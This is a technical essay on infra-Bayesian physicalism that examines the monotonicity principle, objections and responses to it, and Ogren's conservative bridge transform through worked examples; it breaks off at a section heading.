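One might object that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't keep assuming the worst about everything. In the worst case, it could have a stroke in the next few seconds, but one of its hypotheses may put a low upper limit on the probability of that. If experience supports that hypothesis, the agent relies on it and makes plans for next week. On this view, the agent keeps assuming the worst only about things it could never find out.

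The objection does answer a cruder charge from the discussion of Matolcsi's post, that a worst-case agent would willingly do horrible things because it expects everything to be horrible anyway. An agent with an intact chair in front of it soon learns that something keeps chairs intact, so it has no reason to think the chair is as good as broken, or to break it. It can likewise learn that the people around it are mostly not in agony.

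But the hidden copies in Matolcsi's argument are in places the agent can't check. Filan and Kosoy discussed a similar case on AXRP, in which an agent sees one bit a day. An infra-Bayesian agent can learn the pattern in the even-numbered bits while remaining completely ignorant of how the odd-numbered ones behave. This is one of the theory's strengths, but it also means that learning about the even bits need not reduce the agent's ignorance about the odd ones. In the same way, an agent could inspect a million rooms, find no torture, and still allow for a trillion copies inside quarks.

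Learning can therefore protect things whose condition the agent observes, if its loss treats them as distinct from anything hidden, but not a victim whose suffering might have an exact copy out of sight. A limit on hidden copies would have to come from the agent's prior, or from a general theory that the agent can test in the places it observes and that also covers the places it can't.

### Counting every copy in full

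Matolcsi suggested that the problem could be patched by counting every copy in full, with no discount. The torture of one more person would then weigh as much as a million ice creams, however many hidden copies there were. He noted that the physicalist theory would need reworking, since its loss doesn't depend on the number of copies. Even with the patch, he thought the problem was a sign of a serious weakness in infra-Bayesianism.

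The patch also conflicts with Kosoy's requirement that loss functions be bounded. In a discussion of unbounded utilities, Kosoy said that physicalist losses should be bounded for the same reason as Cartesian ones. A bounded loss cannot keep growing in proportion to an unlimited number of copies.

Suppose the ceiling on the loss is equivalent to a billion ice creams. If each victim counts for a million ice creams, a thousand victims reach the ceiling, and the next one adds nothing. An agent whose beliefs allow more than a thousand hidden victims therefore gets the same worst-case loss whether or not it tortures somebody. Raising the ceiling doesn't change this if the number of hidden victims has no limit, because some number of them will still reach it.

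Removing the bound doesn't help either. If every copy counts in full and there could be any number of them, the worst-case loss is infinite whatever the agent does, so the agent can't compare its options. The same happens with square-root badness, because the square root also grows without limit.

The result is the same if total badness approaches the ceiling gradually, for example if n copies have a total badness of n/(n + 1) times the ceiling. With no limit on hidden copies, the worst case comes arbitrarily close to the ceiling with or without the extra victim. For any bounded badness that never falls as copies are added, the upper limit is the same in both cases. So once the loss is bounded and hidden copies are unlimited, Matolcsi no longer needs a separate assumption about how badness grows. His conclusion also becomes exact, and the agent gives no weight to the extra victim.

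Counting in full can work for some kinds of limit on the number of copies. Suppose the agent believes that at most a trillion copies are hidden, whatever it does, and the ceiling is high enough for all of them to count. Torturing one more person then raises the worst case from a trillion victims to a trillion and one, and the agent counts the extra victim in full. Suppose instead that it believes only that the universe has room for a trillion victims in total. The worst case is then a trillion with or without the torture, so the agent is indifferent again. The patch therefore depends on what the agent believes about hidden places, as the original argument does.

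### A worst case that drifts towards disorder

Another commenter on Matolcsi's post proposed changing the worst-case rule itself. The commenter thought pessimism is usually sensible because most of what people care about is already well arranged, so random changes to a human body or a city nearly always make it worse. An agent that misunderstands its surroundings adds this kind of randomness to its plans, and it also tends to pick options whose value it has overestimated.

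But some situations are worse than disorder. On a multiple-choice test with five options per question, random guessing scores 20% on average, while someone who deliberately picks wrong answers scores 0, so randomising some of those answers would raise the score. Similarly, in a world that a powerful enemy has designed to maximise suffering, disruption will probably help, but a worst-case agent would expect its interference to make things even worse.

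Under the proposal, which the commenter called "Meso-Bayesianism", the designer gives a completely disordered world a value of zero. The agent assumes that everything uncertain turns out as close to zero as its beliefs allow, instead of as badly as they allow. An outcome with negative loss is better than disorder, and one with positive loss is worse.

| Expected losses that the agent's beliefs allow | Score under the worst-case rule | Score under the proposal |
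|---|---|---|
| −10 to −2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 to 100 | 100 | 0 |
| exactly 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 to 100 | 100 | 10 |

This would deal with the torture example, because the agent would no longer assume that there is suffering inside quarks, so the new victim would count in full. The agent could even act on a preference that a program not run. If its loss is 1 when the program runs and 0 when it doesn't, a plan under which the program certainly runs scores 1, and a plan that leaves open whether it runs scores 0.

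The table also shows that the agent would prefer a plan whose expected loss could be as high as 100 to one with a certain loss of 1. When every possibility is bad, it assumes the least bad one, which is dangerous if it faces a capable enemy. Kosoy explained on AXRP that the worst-case rule guarantees a minimum level of performance as long as the true environment is in the agent's set. Under the proposal, the agent would lose that guarantee whenever something worse than disorder is possible.

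Nobody has worked out the mathematics of the proposal, and the commenter did not know how it would affect the existing proofs. The proposed rule cannot simply replace the worst-case rule in Kosoy and Appel's definitions, because every ultracontribution includes the contribution with no mass, whose expected loss is 0. An agent that looked for the expected loss closest to zero would always choose that contribution, so every policy would get the same score.

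## Ways of keeping the principle

The monotonicity principle conflicts with the common human view that some lives are worse than no life at all. One response is to leave the mathematics alone and explain that view so that the conflict is harmless. Kosoy and Appel listed four responses in 2021, roughly in order of plausibility. In the comments, a reader asked how the theory could model people, who easily imagine outcomes worse than death. Kosoy first answered "I don't know", then listed six possibilities, roughly ordered from boring to weird.

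| Response | Place in the 2021 post (most plausible first) | Place in the comments (most boring first) |
|---|---|---|
| The theory is wrong or incomplete | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Humans are not physicalists | 1 | 3 |
| Humans are not physicalists, and should conclude that a simulator or deity exists | not listed | 4 |
| The universe has room for only so many computations | not listed | 5 |
| People are mistaken that hell is worse than death | not listed | 6 |
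| No agent is certain that death is final | 3 | not listed |
| Accept the consequences | 4 | not listed |

Repairing the theory means changing the bridge transform, as in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. The other responses keep the 2021 version.

### Humans may not be physicalists

The response Kosoy and Appel found most plausible is that the principle applies only to perfect physicalists, which humans are not. Our ancestors did not need to see themselves as one program among many to survive. People took many centuries to stop treating human minds as metaphysically special, and Kosoy suggests this is also why science took so long to appear. On this view, explaining human preferences requires a theory of Cartesian agents that live in a physicalist universe.

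Kosoy and Appel suggested that such a theory might contain a "theory of epiphenomena". A physicalist hypothesis specifies which copies of a person the universe runs, but not which of them "I" will turn out to be, and a Cartesian person might use a theory of epiphenomena to predict this. If the theory gives equal chances of being either of two copies, with losses of 0.3 and 0.8, the person averages the losses and would rather the second copy did not run, which breaks the principle.

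Kosoy's separate work on copying shows why such predictions are hard to specify. Suppose 1,000 robots each toss a fair coin, and every robot that sees heads then makes one copy of itself. This leaves about 1,000 robots that remember heads and 500 that remember tails, so a robot picked at random remembers heads with probability 2/3. If the robots that see tails make the copies instead, the probability is 1/3. The chance of having seen heads therefore depends on what the robots do after the toss. In an ordinary Cartesian environment, an observation can't depend on later actions.

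Kosoy argues that an infra-Bayesian robot can still learn to act well in such a population, and that this works for any fixed way of weighting the copies. The robot therefore needs no beliefs about how to count minds, but its preferences must specify the weights. In the example with two copies, the second copy raises the loss by 0.25 if the weights are equal, but by only 0.005 if the second copy has a weight of 1%. Without specified weights, we could tell that the extra copy is bad, but not whether preventing it is worth serious effort.

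A theory about which copy "I" will be also covers only a person's own future, so it doesn't apply to a stranger in agony whom the person will never be. The broader claim that humans are not physicalists could cover the stranger, but somebody still has to supply a theory that does.

Matolcsi's views also give a reason to doubt that people reject the principle because they do not accept physicalism. He thinks that a perfect simulation of torture is about as bad as the torture itself, and he discounts copies. He therefore shares, at least approximately, two of the theory's least intuitive commitments, but he still finds it abhorrent to create people who suffer. If accepting physicalism were enough to remove that reaction, sharing these commitments should have at least weakened his.

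Even if the claim about humans is true, it does not help an AI meant to serve them. Suppose a non-physicalist user wants a program not to run, and a physicalist AI learns this preference perfectly. The AI's own beliefs are still downward closed in α, so it acts on the monotone envelope of the user's loss and ignores the preference. Kosoy and Appel accepted, as the default conclusion for AI alignment, that the theory needs to be generalised.

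A commenter on Matolcsi's review suggested that the theory might work if Kosoy used it only to study how capable agents can be, and kept questions of value separate. This suggestion faces the same difficulty, because the agent will still evaluate any values added later through its downward-closed beliefs.

Kosoy takes the idea further with a fourth possibility in the comments. If humans are Cartesian agents and thought for long enough, they might become convinced that a simulator or deity runs their world, and they would be right by their own standards. A possible reason, from Kosoy and Appel's 2021 argument about Cartesian AI, is that somebody who simulates a Cartesian agent can make its inputs easy to locate, which keeps the bridge rules short. The simulation hypothesis is then much simpler than the ordinary one, so an agent that prefers simple hypotheses becomes overwhelmingly confident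 in it.

Kosoy and Appel presented this as a weakness of Cartesian agents. The simulator could wait until the agent completely trusts the simulation, then make the simulation diverge from reality so that the agent takes an irreversible action that benefits the simulator. Anyone who argues that human preferences are Cartesian would have to explain why humans should accept the same weakness.

Kosoy later told Matolcsi of one more approach to explaining or avoiding the principle, under the name "transcartesian agents".

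### Uncertainty about death

For a selfish physicalist agent, death is at least as bad as any way of living on. Kosoy and Appel's third response is that no agent is ever certain that dying will end its existence. Death is irreversible, so the agent has no experience of what follows it. Unless its prior is dogmatic, it gives some probability to an afterlife. This makes dying better than the worst possible outcome, so an agent that obeys the principle may choose to die because it believes it may continue to exist, even though it doesn't prefer non-existence.

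Suppose the agent's losses run from 0 to 1. Death without an afterlife has a loss of 1, a life of agony has a loss of 0.9 and a pleasant afterlife has a loss of 0.2. If the agent gives the pleasant afterlife a probability p, and otherwise expects nothing, the expected loss of dying is

0.2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.8p

This is below 0.9 if p is greater than 1/8. If the agony has a loss of 0.99, p only needs to be greater than 1/80. The explanation therefore works best for the most extreme suffering, where the wish to die is also easiest to understand.

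But the agent needs a hypothesis on which its code definitely keeps running with pleasant inputs. The 2021 bridge transform always leaves an afterlife possible. This isn't enough, because the agent assumes the worst case, in which there is none.

The response also has the odd consequence that a selfish agent obeying the principle cannot have fear of hell as a reason to stay alive, as some people do. Under the principle, an afterlife of torment cannot be worse than no afterlife, so uncertainty about what follows death can make dying more attractive to the agent but never less.

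This reading is harder to apply to people who are sure that death is final. It implies that somebody in the first example who wants to die must secretly give a pleasant afterlife a probability of more than one in eight. It also implies that, other things being equal, losing faith in an afterlife should make people less willing to die to escape pain. Someone who asks for an end to unbearable pain *because* nothing will follow is describing the preference that the principle rules out, and attributing the request to a belief in an afterlife contradicts what that person says.

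Kosoy and Appel say that similar reasoning applies to unselfish agents, with the destruction of everything they care about in place of death. It can also explain some cases of mercy, such as wanting a suffering animal put down, by supposing that the person gives some probability to a pleasant afterlife for the animal.

The response explains why an agent might want a life to end, but not why it would want a miserable life never to begin, as when it wants to leave a simulation of agony switched off. Nobody dies in that case, and the choice can be repeated and observed any number of times. The agent also has no reason to think that leaving the computer off will cause a pleasant version of the same life to run somewhere else.

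### Perhaps nothing is worse than death

The weirdest possibility on Kosoy's second list is that people are confused when they judge hell to be worse than death. Kosoy suggested that this could be so if people in hell have no qualia, meaning that there is nothing it feels like to be them, or if people are wrong about which future copy of themselves matters.

The second idea starts from the rule that only the best-off future copy counts, which Kosoy considers natural for physicalists. It adds the assumption that a "dead copy" always exists alongside the visible person. Then, if something worse than death happens to the visible person, their subjective experience passes to the dead copy instead.

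Suppose someone assigns a loss of 0.6 to death and 0.9 to a life of agony. With a dead copy always available, the loss of the life of agony becomes the smaller of the two, 0.6. Every outcome rated worse than death now has the same loss as death, so death is tied for worst and the principle holds. Outcomes rated better than death keep their original losses.

This makes the preferences consistent, but it depends entirely on the dead copy. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a copy exists only where the universe runs the agent's code. A dead copy is by definition one that the universe does not run, so there is nothing for the experience to pass to.

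The suggestion about qualia fits the theory no better. A person in hell screams, begs for it to stop and remembers it afterwards, and the program that produces this behaviour runs like any other. If the person feels nothing, a computation can produce reports of agony without containing any. The theory could distinguish it from a computation that does contain agony only if the two ran different programs. Kosoy gave no reason why a program should stop producing experience once its pain becomes worse than death, and if it did, a torturer could end a victim's suffering by increasing the pain.

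Either idea could apply to other people as well as to oneself, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. If a victim's experience always passes into a dead copy, or vanishes, then torture beyond a certain point would do no further harm.

Another commenter suggested an evolutionary explanation for why people might make such a mistake. Some situations would have left our ancestors with almost no chance of passing anything on, so evolution gave them a very strong aversion to the kinds of suffering that signal such situations. The commenter compared this aversion to a "subagent" obsessed with avoiding intense pain. It usually helps people survive, but it is so strong that it can sometimes outweigh the wish to live. This trait would have persisted if that mostly happened when people's prospects were already so poor that dying made little difference to what they passed on. The preference for non-existence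 would then be a side effect of a crude mechanism. The commenter thought that evolution with unlimited computing power would have built minds that never preferred non-existence.

The commenter called this "handwave-y" and did not claim much confidence in it. The last step is doubtful even as biology, since evolution favours the spread of genes rather than the survival of individuals. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal to defend her colony, and more computing power would not obviously have produced a bee that refused to sting.

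An evolutionary origin also doesn't show that a preference is mistaken. The desire to live evolved too, and the selection pressure to exaggerate it was much stronger. If that origin discredits the wish to escape agony by dying, it discredits the wish to survive at least as much. The explanation also concerns a person's own pain, and someone who objects to simulating a stranger in agony isn't trying to escape their own pain.

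### When every life takes the place of another

Kosoy's fifth possibility directly addresses the suffering of others. It relies on the same limit on computing resources as Kosoy's argument that an AI would not waste them on suffering, but uses this limit to explain human preferences. When people say that a life of torture is bad, they might be expressing that the same resources could have been used much better.

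Suppose, for example, that the universe has room for exactly 100 different programs of equal size. A loss starts at 100, falls by 1 for each happy life, rises by 5 for each life of torture and does not change for a program that calculates digits of pi. This loss breaks the principle. Subtracting 5 from each program's effect gives a new loss, which a happy life lowers by 6, a pi program lowers by 5 and a life of torture leaves unchanged. The new loss starts at 600 to keep the totals comparable.

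| What the universe runs | Original loss | Shifted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 happy lives | 0 | 0 |
| 100 pi programs | 100 | 100 |
| 100 lives of torture | 600 | 600 |
| nothing | 100 | 600 |

The shifted loss obeys the principle because no program raises it. It also equals the original loss for every mixture of 100 programs, since the shift subtracts a total of 500 from each mixture's loss and the higher starting point adds 500 back. As long as the universe is full, nobody could tell from a person's choices which of the two losses they have.

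The method works for any loss that adds up separate scores for programs of equal size. It also fits the way a physicalist agent forms beliefs. The agent can't believe that at most 100 programs are running, because the bridge transform always allows for more. But with a loss that obeys the principle, the agent judges a plan by what the plan guarantees will run, and a finite universe limits how much a plan can guarantee.

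The two losses disagree when there is room to spare. Under the shifted loss, every unused place counts the same as a life of torture, so an empty universe is as bad as one filled with torture. A couple who decide not to conceive a child who would live only in pain are usually not making room for a happier child, but under the shifted loss their decision achieves nothing unless something else fills the place. Human attitudes to suffering developed in a world with plenty of unused room, which is where the finite-universe argument explains them least well.

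It also doesn't explain why a selfish agent would want to die. Its death may free resources for other people, but a selfish loss function doesn't depend on how they fare. The agent would gain only if the resources went to running a better-off copy of itself.

### Accepting the consequences

Kosoy and Appel's last and least plausible response was to accept the principle's consequences as correct. People would then have to change their minds about which outcomes are worse than nothing, and agree that a universe containing only torture is no worse than an empty one. This response applies to every case the principle covers, including the suffering of others, because it does not try to explain any of them away.

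One reader who had been thinking about Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, a book on reasoning about one's own place in the world, found this easier to accept than most. The reader had already begun to see "amount of existence" as the fundamental quantity in reality, and became slightly more confident in infra-Bayesianism on learning that it required something similar. But the physicalist theory does not measure amounts of existence in the most obvious sense, since a thousand identical runs of a mind count the same as one.

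A more general argument for accepting the principle could start from Kosoy's conjecture that all sufficiently advanced minds eventually converge on one type. Kosoy's best guess is that the theory describes part of that type. If so, human preferences against running computations might disappear as people came to understand themselves better, and one could see those preferences as an early mistake.

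The derivation of the principle gives little support to this conclusion, because it shows only that a limit on the agent's knowledge stops it from acting on certain wishes. Someone locked in a room with no way to call for help can't act on a wish to save a drowning child outside, but the wish is not mistaken. To turn the principle into a claim about what is good, one would have to show that the limit on knowledge is unavoidable and that a wish nobody could act on has no moral weight.

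Kosoy and Appel thought their readers could wait to choose between these responses. They expected further work on agents that obey the principle to be useful either way. It might uncover a natural extension of the theory without the principle, or at least clarify what such an extension has to achieve.

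## The conservative bridge transform

Kosoy later found an extension of the theory that has no monotonicity principle. Marcus Ogren presented it in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (April 2025), which credits Kosoy with all of the mathematics. The extension changes which beliefs about α the agent can hold. The agent still assumes the worst case, and α still records what the physical world reveals about computations.

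In 2021, these beliefs always came from the bridge transform, so they were downward closed in α. Ogren starts with the beliefs themselves and sets out conditions that any belief about pairs (y, α) should meet, which do not include downward closure in α.

### Two conditions on a belief

Ogren calls a belief that meets the conditions a computationalist hypothesis. It is an ultracontribution B over pairs (y, α) for which the following hold:

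1. B gives mass only to pairs in which y is a member of α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, the following procedure turns each contribution in B into another member of B. Replace y with s(y) in every pair, leaving α as it is, then discard the mass of every pair whose new y is outside its α.

In symbols, the second condition is

χ (s × id)∗ B ⊆ B for every s: Γ → Γ

This is the swap test from the 2021 definition with the physical states removed. It compares the result of a swap with B itself, whereas the 2021 test compared it with a hypothesis about outputs and physics.

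Suppose Γ contains only three possible outputs for the program that computes 7 × 9: 42, 61 and 63. The table shows what the swap condition requires if B contains a contribution with all its mass on one pair.

| B allows | B must then also allow |
|---|---|
| output 63 with α = {42, 61, 63} | outputs 42 and 61 with the same α |
| output 63 with α = {61, 63} | output 61 with the same α |
| output 63 with α = {63} | no other output |

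In the first row, nothing in the world depends on the answer, so an agent that allows for 63 must also allow for 42 and 61. In the second row, the world contains some information about the answer, but not enough to settle it. For example, somebody may have noticed that 7 and 9 are both odd, which rules out 42. The agent can be certain that 7 × 9 = 63 only in the third row, where the program is running.

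The conditions do not require the reverse. A belief that allows 63 with α = {42, 61, 63} does not also have to allow 63 with α = {63}. The agent can be certain that nothing in the world computes 7 × 9, as long as it stays uncertain about the answer.

The swap condition also links two programs if the agent knows they always give the same output, as with 7 × 9 and 9 × 7. Every member of α must be a possibility, so α contains only universes in which the two outputs match. If α settles one output, it settles the other, so either both programs are running or neither is.

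Proposition 4 covers a program whose output determines whether another program runs. Suppose a machine runs Q if P outputs 0, and nothing runs Q if P outputs 1. If α didn't determine P's output, the agent could swap one output for the other without changing α. But α determines whether Q is running, so Q would be running under both outputs or under neither, which contradicts how the machine works. So α must determine P's output, which means P is running. This argument assumes that P has only two possible outputs; if it has more, α may determine only whether the output is one of those that make Q run.

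Ogren shows that averaging computationalist hypotheses with fixed weights gives another computationalist hypothesis, and so does keeping only the contributions they share. An agent can therefore still average over rival theories of physics, as in the 2021 formulation.

### Building the belief from physics

An agent that starts with a theory of physics must turn a hypothesis Θ about pairs (y, x) into a belief about which computations are running. The conservative bridge transform, CBr(Θ), does this by selecting from the 2021 transform the contributions in which as little as possible is running.

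The selection uses the ranking from Proposition 2.4, which Ogren calls the information order. Moving mass to smaller sets α, or removing it, lowers a contribution's rank. A contribution in Br(Θ) is maximal if no other contribution in Br(Θ) ranks above it, so enlarging any of its sets α or adding mass anywhere would give something the 2021 transform does not allow.

Definition 5 then has five steps:

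1. Take Br(Θ), the 2021 transform.
2. Keep only the maximal contributions.
3. Add everything that swaps produce from them.
4. Add all weighted averages of the contributions collected so far, and the limits of such averages. This gives the closed convex hull.
5. Add every contribution that has no more mass on any triple than one of those already included.

The second step is the main one. The third makes sure the result meets the swap condition, and the last two turn it into an ultracontribution.

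In the earlier lamp example, the lamp is lit exactly when P outputs 1, and nothing depends on Q. With y = 10 and a lit lamp, both α = {10} and α = {10, 11} pass the 2021 swap test. The second step keeps only the largest set that passes, α = {10, 11}, for which P is running and Q is not. The third step adds the version in which Q outputs 1, with y = 11 and the same α. In the conservative transform of this hypothesis, P is always running and Q never is.

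Kosoy's intuitive reading is that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

### Two kinds of downward closure

The fifth step is also a downward closure, but it only removes mass, as in every ultracontribution. It never moves mass to a smaller α, so it doesn't restore the downward closure in α that produced the monotonicity principle.

If the fifth step used the information order instead, it would undo the second step. Every contribution in Br(Θ) is maximal or ranks below a maximal one, so the procedure would restore all of these contributions and produce the 2021 transform.

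The conservative transform never allows anything that the 2021 transform rules out, because each step after the second produces contributions that were already in Br(Θ). Dropping α from the result still gives back Θ, so the agent's beliefs about outputs and physics stay the same and only its beliefs about which computations are running become narrower.

The new transform therefore doesn't help a Bayesian agent. Contributions that have lost no mass still make every program run, so the agent still needs Knightian uncertainty about outputs.

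### The unreliable lamp again

Ogren does not apply Definition 5 to the unreliable lamp, but the calculation is short. The lamp is lit with probability 0.3 if P outputs 0 and 0.6 if P outputs 1. The agent again has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output.

The table shows three contributions from the 2021 transform, all with output 0 and a total mass of 1.

| Dark, α = {0} | Dark, α = {0, 1} | Lit, α = {0} | Lit, α = {0, 1} | Probability that P is running |
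|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each row ranks above the one before it because some mass has moved from α = {0} to α = {0, 1}. The last row, which is the contribution from the 2021 proof, is maximal because the swap test allows a mass of at most 0.4 on a dark lamp with α = {0, 1}. The conservative transform therefore keeps only the last row.

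With output 1, the maximal contribution assigns 0.4 to a dark lamp with α = {0, 1}, 0.3 to a lit lamp with α = {0, 1}, and 0.3 to a lit lamp with α = {1}. P again runs with probability 0.3.

The agent can also divide the mass between the outputs. Suppose output 0 has weight w, output 1 has weight 1 − w, and no mass is missing. One swap changes 0 to 1 and leaves 1 unchanged. Output 1 already has a fraction 1 − w of the mass that the hypothesis allows it, so the mass that arrives from output 0 can add at most 0.4w on a dark lamp. On a lit lamp, only 0.3w is available to move from output 0. P's "not running" mass with output 0 is therefore at most 0.7w. The same argument for output 1 gives at most 0.7(1 − w), so the total is at most 0.7. Averaging the two maximal contributions above reaches this total for any w.

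The remaining steps don't change the result. A swap never alters α, so it cannot make P run where P was not running. Averaging contributions that all give a probability of 0.3 that P is running yields the same probability, and removing mass produces only contributions with total mass below 1. Among contributions that have lost no mass, the largest probability that P is running has therefore fallen from 1 to 0.3. The smallest is also 0.3, so the agent no longer has Knightian uncertainty about this probability.

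If the lamp behaves the same way whatever P outputs, the answer is 0. We can then move all the mass of any contribution in the 2021 transform to α = {0, 1}, and the result still passes the swap test, so P is not running in any maximal contribution.

| Lamp's behaviour under the two outputs | Probability of "running", 2021 transform | Probability of "running", conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
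| identical | anything from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) | anything from 0.3 to 1 | 0.3 |
| no overlap | 1 | 1 |

Both columns cover only contributions that have lost no mass. In the conservative column, the probability is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Kosoy's remark to Filan that the overlap determines the probability of a program running was too strong for the 2021 transform, but it holds for the conservative one. The first row also shows the drawbacks of the change. The agent now treats ignorance of any connection as certainty that there is none, and one of the 2021 refinement properties fails.

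### An exception for lost mass

The agent's worst case is a maximum over all contributions, including those that have lost mass, and some of these give "running" slightly more than 0.3. One example is a maximal contribution with a total mass of only 0.85:

| y | α | Lamp | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0} | dark | 0.35 |
| 1 | {0, 1} | dark | 0.2 |
| 1 | {0, 1} | lit | 0.3 |

It resembles an even split between the two outputs, except that the 0.15 for a lit lamp with output 0 is missing. Putting that mass back would break the swap test, because a swap from output 1 to output 0 would then give a lit lamp with output 0 a mass of 0.45, and the hypothesis allows at most 0.3.

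The 0.35 on α = {0} can't move to α = {0, 1} either. Swapping the two outputs would then move the 0.3 on a lit lamp to output 0, which is possible only if output 0 has probability 1. Output 1 would have probability 0, so it couldn't hold the mass that the swap had moved there. The contribution is therefore maximal, and the second step keeps it.

In this example, contributions in the conservative transform put at most 0.35 on "running". If an agent's loss is 1 when P runs and 0 otherwise, its worst-case expected loss is 0.35 rather than 0.3. The difference disappears if every outcome has a large enough loss, because missing mass adds no loss. With a loss of 2 when P runs and 1 when it does not, the contribution above gives 0.35 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.2. A maximal contribution with no missing mass gives 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3, which is the worst case.

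This looks like a side effect of how the definition handles lost mass. It is small here, but it means the conservative transform doesn't reduce exactly to the total variation distance for every loss function, even with a single program.

### An agent that keeps a program from running

Suppose an agent has a loss of 2 when P runs and 1 when it does not, and can choose how to wire the lamp. It can make the lamp always show P's output, leave it unreliable, or disconnect it so that it is dark half the time whatever P outputs. Treating each plan as a separate hypothesis about the lamp gives the following scores.

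| Plan | Worst-case expected loss, 2021 transform | Worst-case expected loss, conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| lamp always shows P's output | 2 | 2 |
| lamp stays unreliable | 2 | 1.3 |
| lamp is disconnected | 2 | 1 |

With the 2021 transform, the agent is indifferent between the three plans because P might be running under any of them, but the agent disconnects the lamp with the conservative transform.

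The agent will also disconnect the lamp even if doing so adds some loss. If disconnecting it adds 0.2, that plan scores 1.2, which is still better than the 1.3 for leaving the lamp alone. Under the 2021 transform, the same added loss would raise the score from 2 to 2.2, so the agent would do nothing.

These losses break the monotonicity principle, so the 2021 agent acts on their monotone envelope instead. Proposition 3.1 proves this by moving mass to smaller sets α. With the lamp disconnected, the conservative transform contains no contribution in which P is running, so the mass cannot be moved this way and the agent uses the loss as the designer wrote it.

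### Checking that the definitions fit together

Ogren separately introduces conditions that a belief about α should meet and a procedure that produces beliefs about α from physics. Three propositions and a corollary show that the procedure produces exactly the beliefs that meet the conditions.

The proofs use α itself as a description of the physical world. The set Φ of physical states can be any finite set, including the set of all possible α. A belief B about pairs (y, α) is then also a hypothesis about outputs and "physics", so either bridge transform can take it as input. The result is about triples (y, α′, α), where α is the original set and α′ is the set the transform derives from it.

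Proposition 1 states that a belief B that meets the first condition is a computationalist hypothesis if and only if Br(B) contains every contribution in B with its pairs (y, α) rewritten as (y, α, α). Ogren proves this by applying the 2021 swap test to such a rewritten contribution. Since α′ and α are the same set, the test has the same effect as swapping and discarding in the original pairs, so passing it is equivalent to meeting the swap condition.

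The proposition also shows how the new requirement relaxes the old one. Applying the 2021 transform again to a belief it produced, then keeping only y and α′, gives the same belief. A computationalist hypothesis only has to be contained in the result of this operation, which may include further possibilities where more programs are running.

Proposition 2 states that dropping the physical states from CBr(Θ) always leaves a computationalist hypothesis. The first condition holds because no step creates a triple with y outside α. The swap condition holds because the third step adds the results of all swaps. A second swap adds nothing new because two swaps in a row keep no more mass than the single swap that combines them, and the fifth step includes every smaller contribution. Averages and limits preserve the condition because swapping an average or limit of contributions gives the average or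 limit of the swapped contributions.

The conservative transform is idempotent (Proposition 3), so applying it again changes nothing. If B is a computationalist hypothesis, keeping only y and α′ from CBr(B) gives exactly B.

The proof first shows that α′ and α are equal in every maximal contribution of Br(B). The set α′ cannot contain a universe missing from α, because swapping to that universe would produce a pair that breaks the first condition. If α′ is smaller than α, enlarging it to match α gives a higher-ranked contribution, and Proposition 1 implies that it is also in Br(B). So the second step of Definition 5 keeps only contributions in which the two sets match. Dropping the extra copy of α turns these into members of B, and the swap condition guarantees that the third step never leads outside B. In the other direction, every contribution in B to which no mass can be added becomes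 maximal when α is written twice. The fifth step then supplies the rest of B.

For example, let B be the belief that P is certainly not running and could have either output. Every pair in B has α = {0, 1}, so α has only one state when treated as a description of physics. Under the 2021 transform, this state has no connection to P, but the transform still adds the possibility that P is running, with α′ = {0} or {1}. It therefore returns a belief larger than B, whereas the conservative transform returns B.

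This matters because α is supposed to contain everything that can be learned about computations from the physical world. Replacing a detailed description of the world with α should therefore not change the agent's conclusions about which computations are running. If applying the transform a second time gave a different result, α would not be a complete summary, and the agent's beliefs would depend on how many times it had applied the transform. The 2021 transform has the same property for the beliefs it produces, but those never include certainty that a program is not running.

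It follows directly that every computationalist hypothesis comes from the conservative transform of some hypothesis about outputs and physics (Corollary 1), because the computationalist hypothesis can itself serve as that hypothesis, with α as the physical state. The agent can therefore hold any belief that meets the two conditions, including that a particular program is not running anywhere.

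## What dropping the principle gains and costs

Under the conservative bridge transform, an agent can act on a preference that a program not run. This matters most for "mindcrime", the harm an AI does when it runs simulations of people who suffer, for example to predict how patients will respond to a treatment. A physicalist agent already gives a simulated person the same standing as a biological one, even when the simulation is part of the agent's own reasoning. But the conservative transform also gives it a reason to avoid simulating someone in agony, which the 2021 transform did not.

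Ogren points out that the agent can still learn something about such a program without running it. Suppose program S simulates a patient during an operation without anaesthetic and outputs everything the patient says. General knowledge about pain lets the agent rule out every output in which the patient chats calmly. Many outputs remain possible, so S is not running. The agent would have to run S to learn the exact words, and if it assigned a high enough loss to running S, it would settle for the rough answer.

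If a designer makes the loss rise only when a single output remains, an agent can narrow a thousand outputs to two without penalty. Because the loss can depend on all of α, the designer could also penalize partial narrowing and programs that calculate earlier stages of the simulation. Ogren does not say how large these penalties should be.

The gain also depends on what the agent believes about places it can't see. A hypothesis that doesn't mention the inside of quarks no longer allows for torture there. But a hypothesis can explicitly leave open whether a hidden machine displays S's output. In the states where it does, no α with more than one output passes the swap test, so S is running. The conservative transform keeps these states, so in the worst case S is already running, and the agent again has no reason to prevent another run.

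Without the principle, the agent can also hold a hypothesis that excludes the hidden machine. In Matolcsi's example, one torture is as bad as a million ice creams are good. If the agent gives 1% probability to a hypothesis in which nobody else is undergoing that torture, committing the torture adds an expected loss equivalent to at least 10,000 ice creams, so the agent refuses to do it for one ice cream.

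### Selfish agents with several copies

Ogren notes that without the principle, selfish agents don't have to count only their best-off copy. The principle allows a sum over programs but rules out averages. The duplicator creates one copy with a loss of 0 and another with a loss of 1. An agent that averages over its copies gives this a loss of 0.5, the same as a coin toss between the two lives, so it has no reason to replace the coin with the duplicator. A designer can also assign a low loss to being switched off, which lets a selfish agent prefer a working off switch to a broken one.

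Some of the newly available rules are dangerous. Suppose an agent has two copies, with losses of 0.3 and 0.8, and averages the loss only over copies that survive to the final step. Killing the second copy lowers the agent's loss from 0.55 to 0.3. No selfish loss that obeys the principle could give the agent this motive.

### When learning a fact adds a possibility

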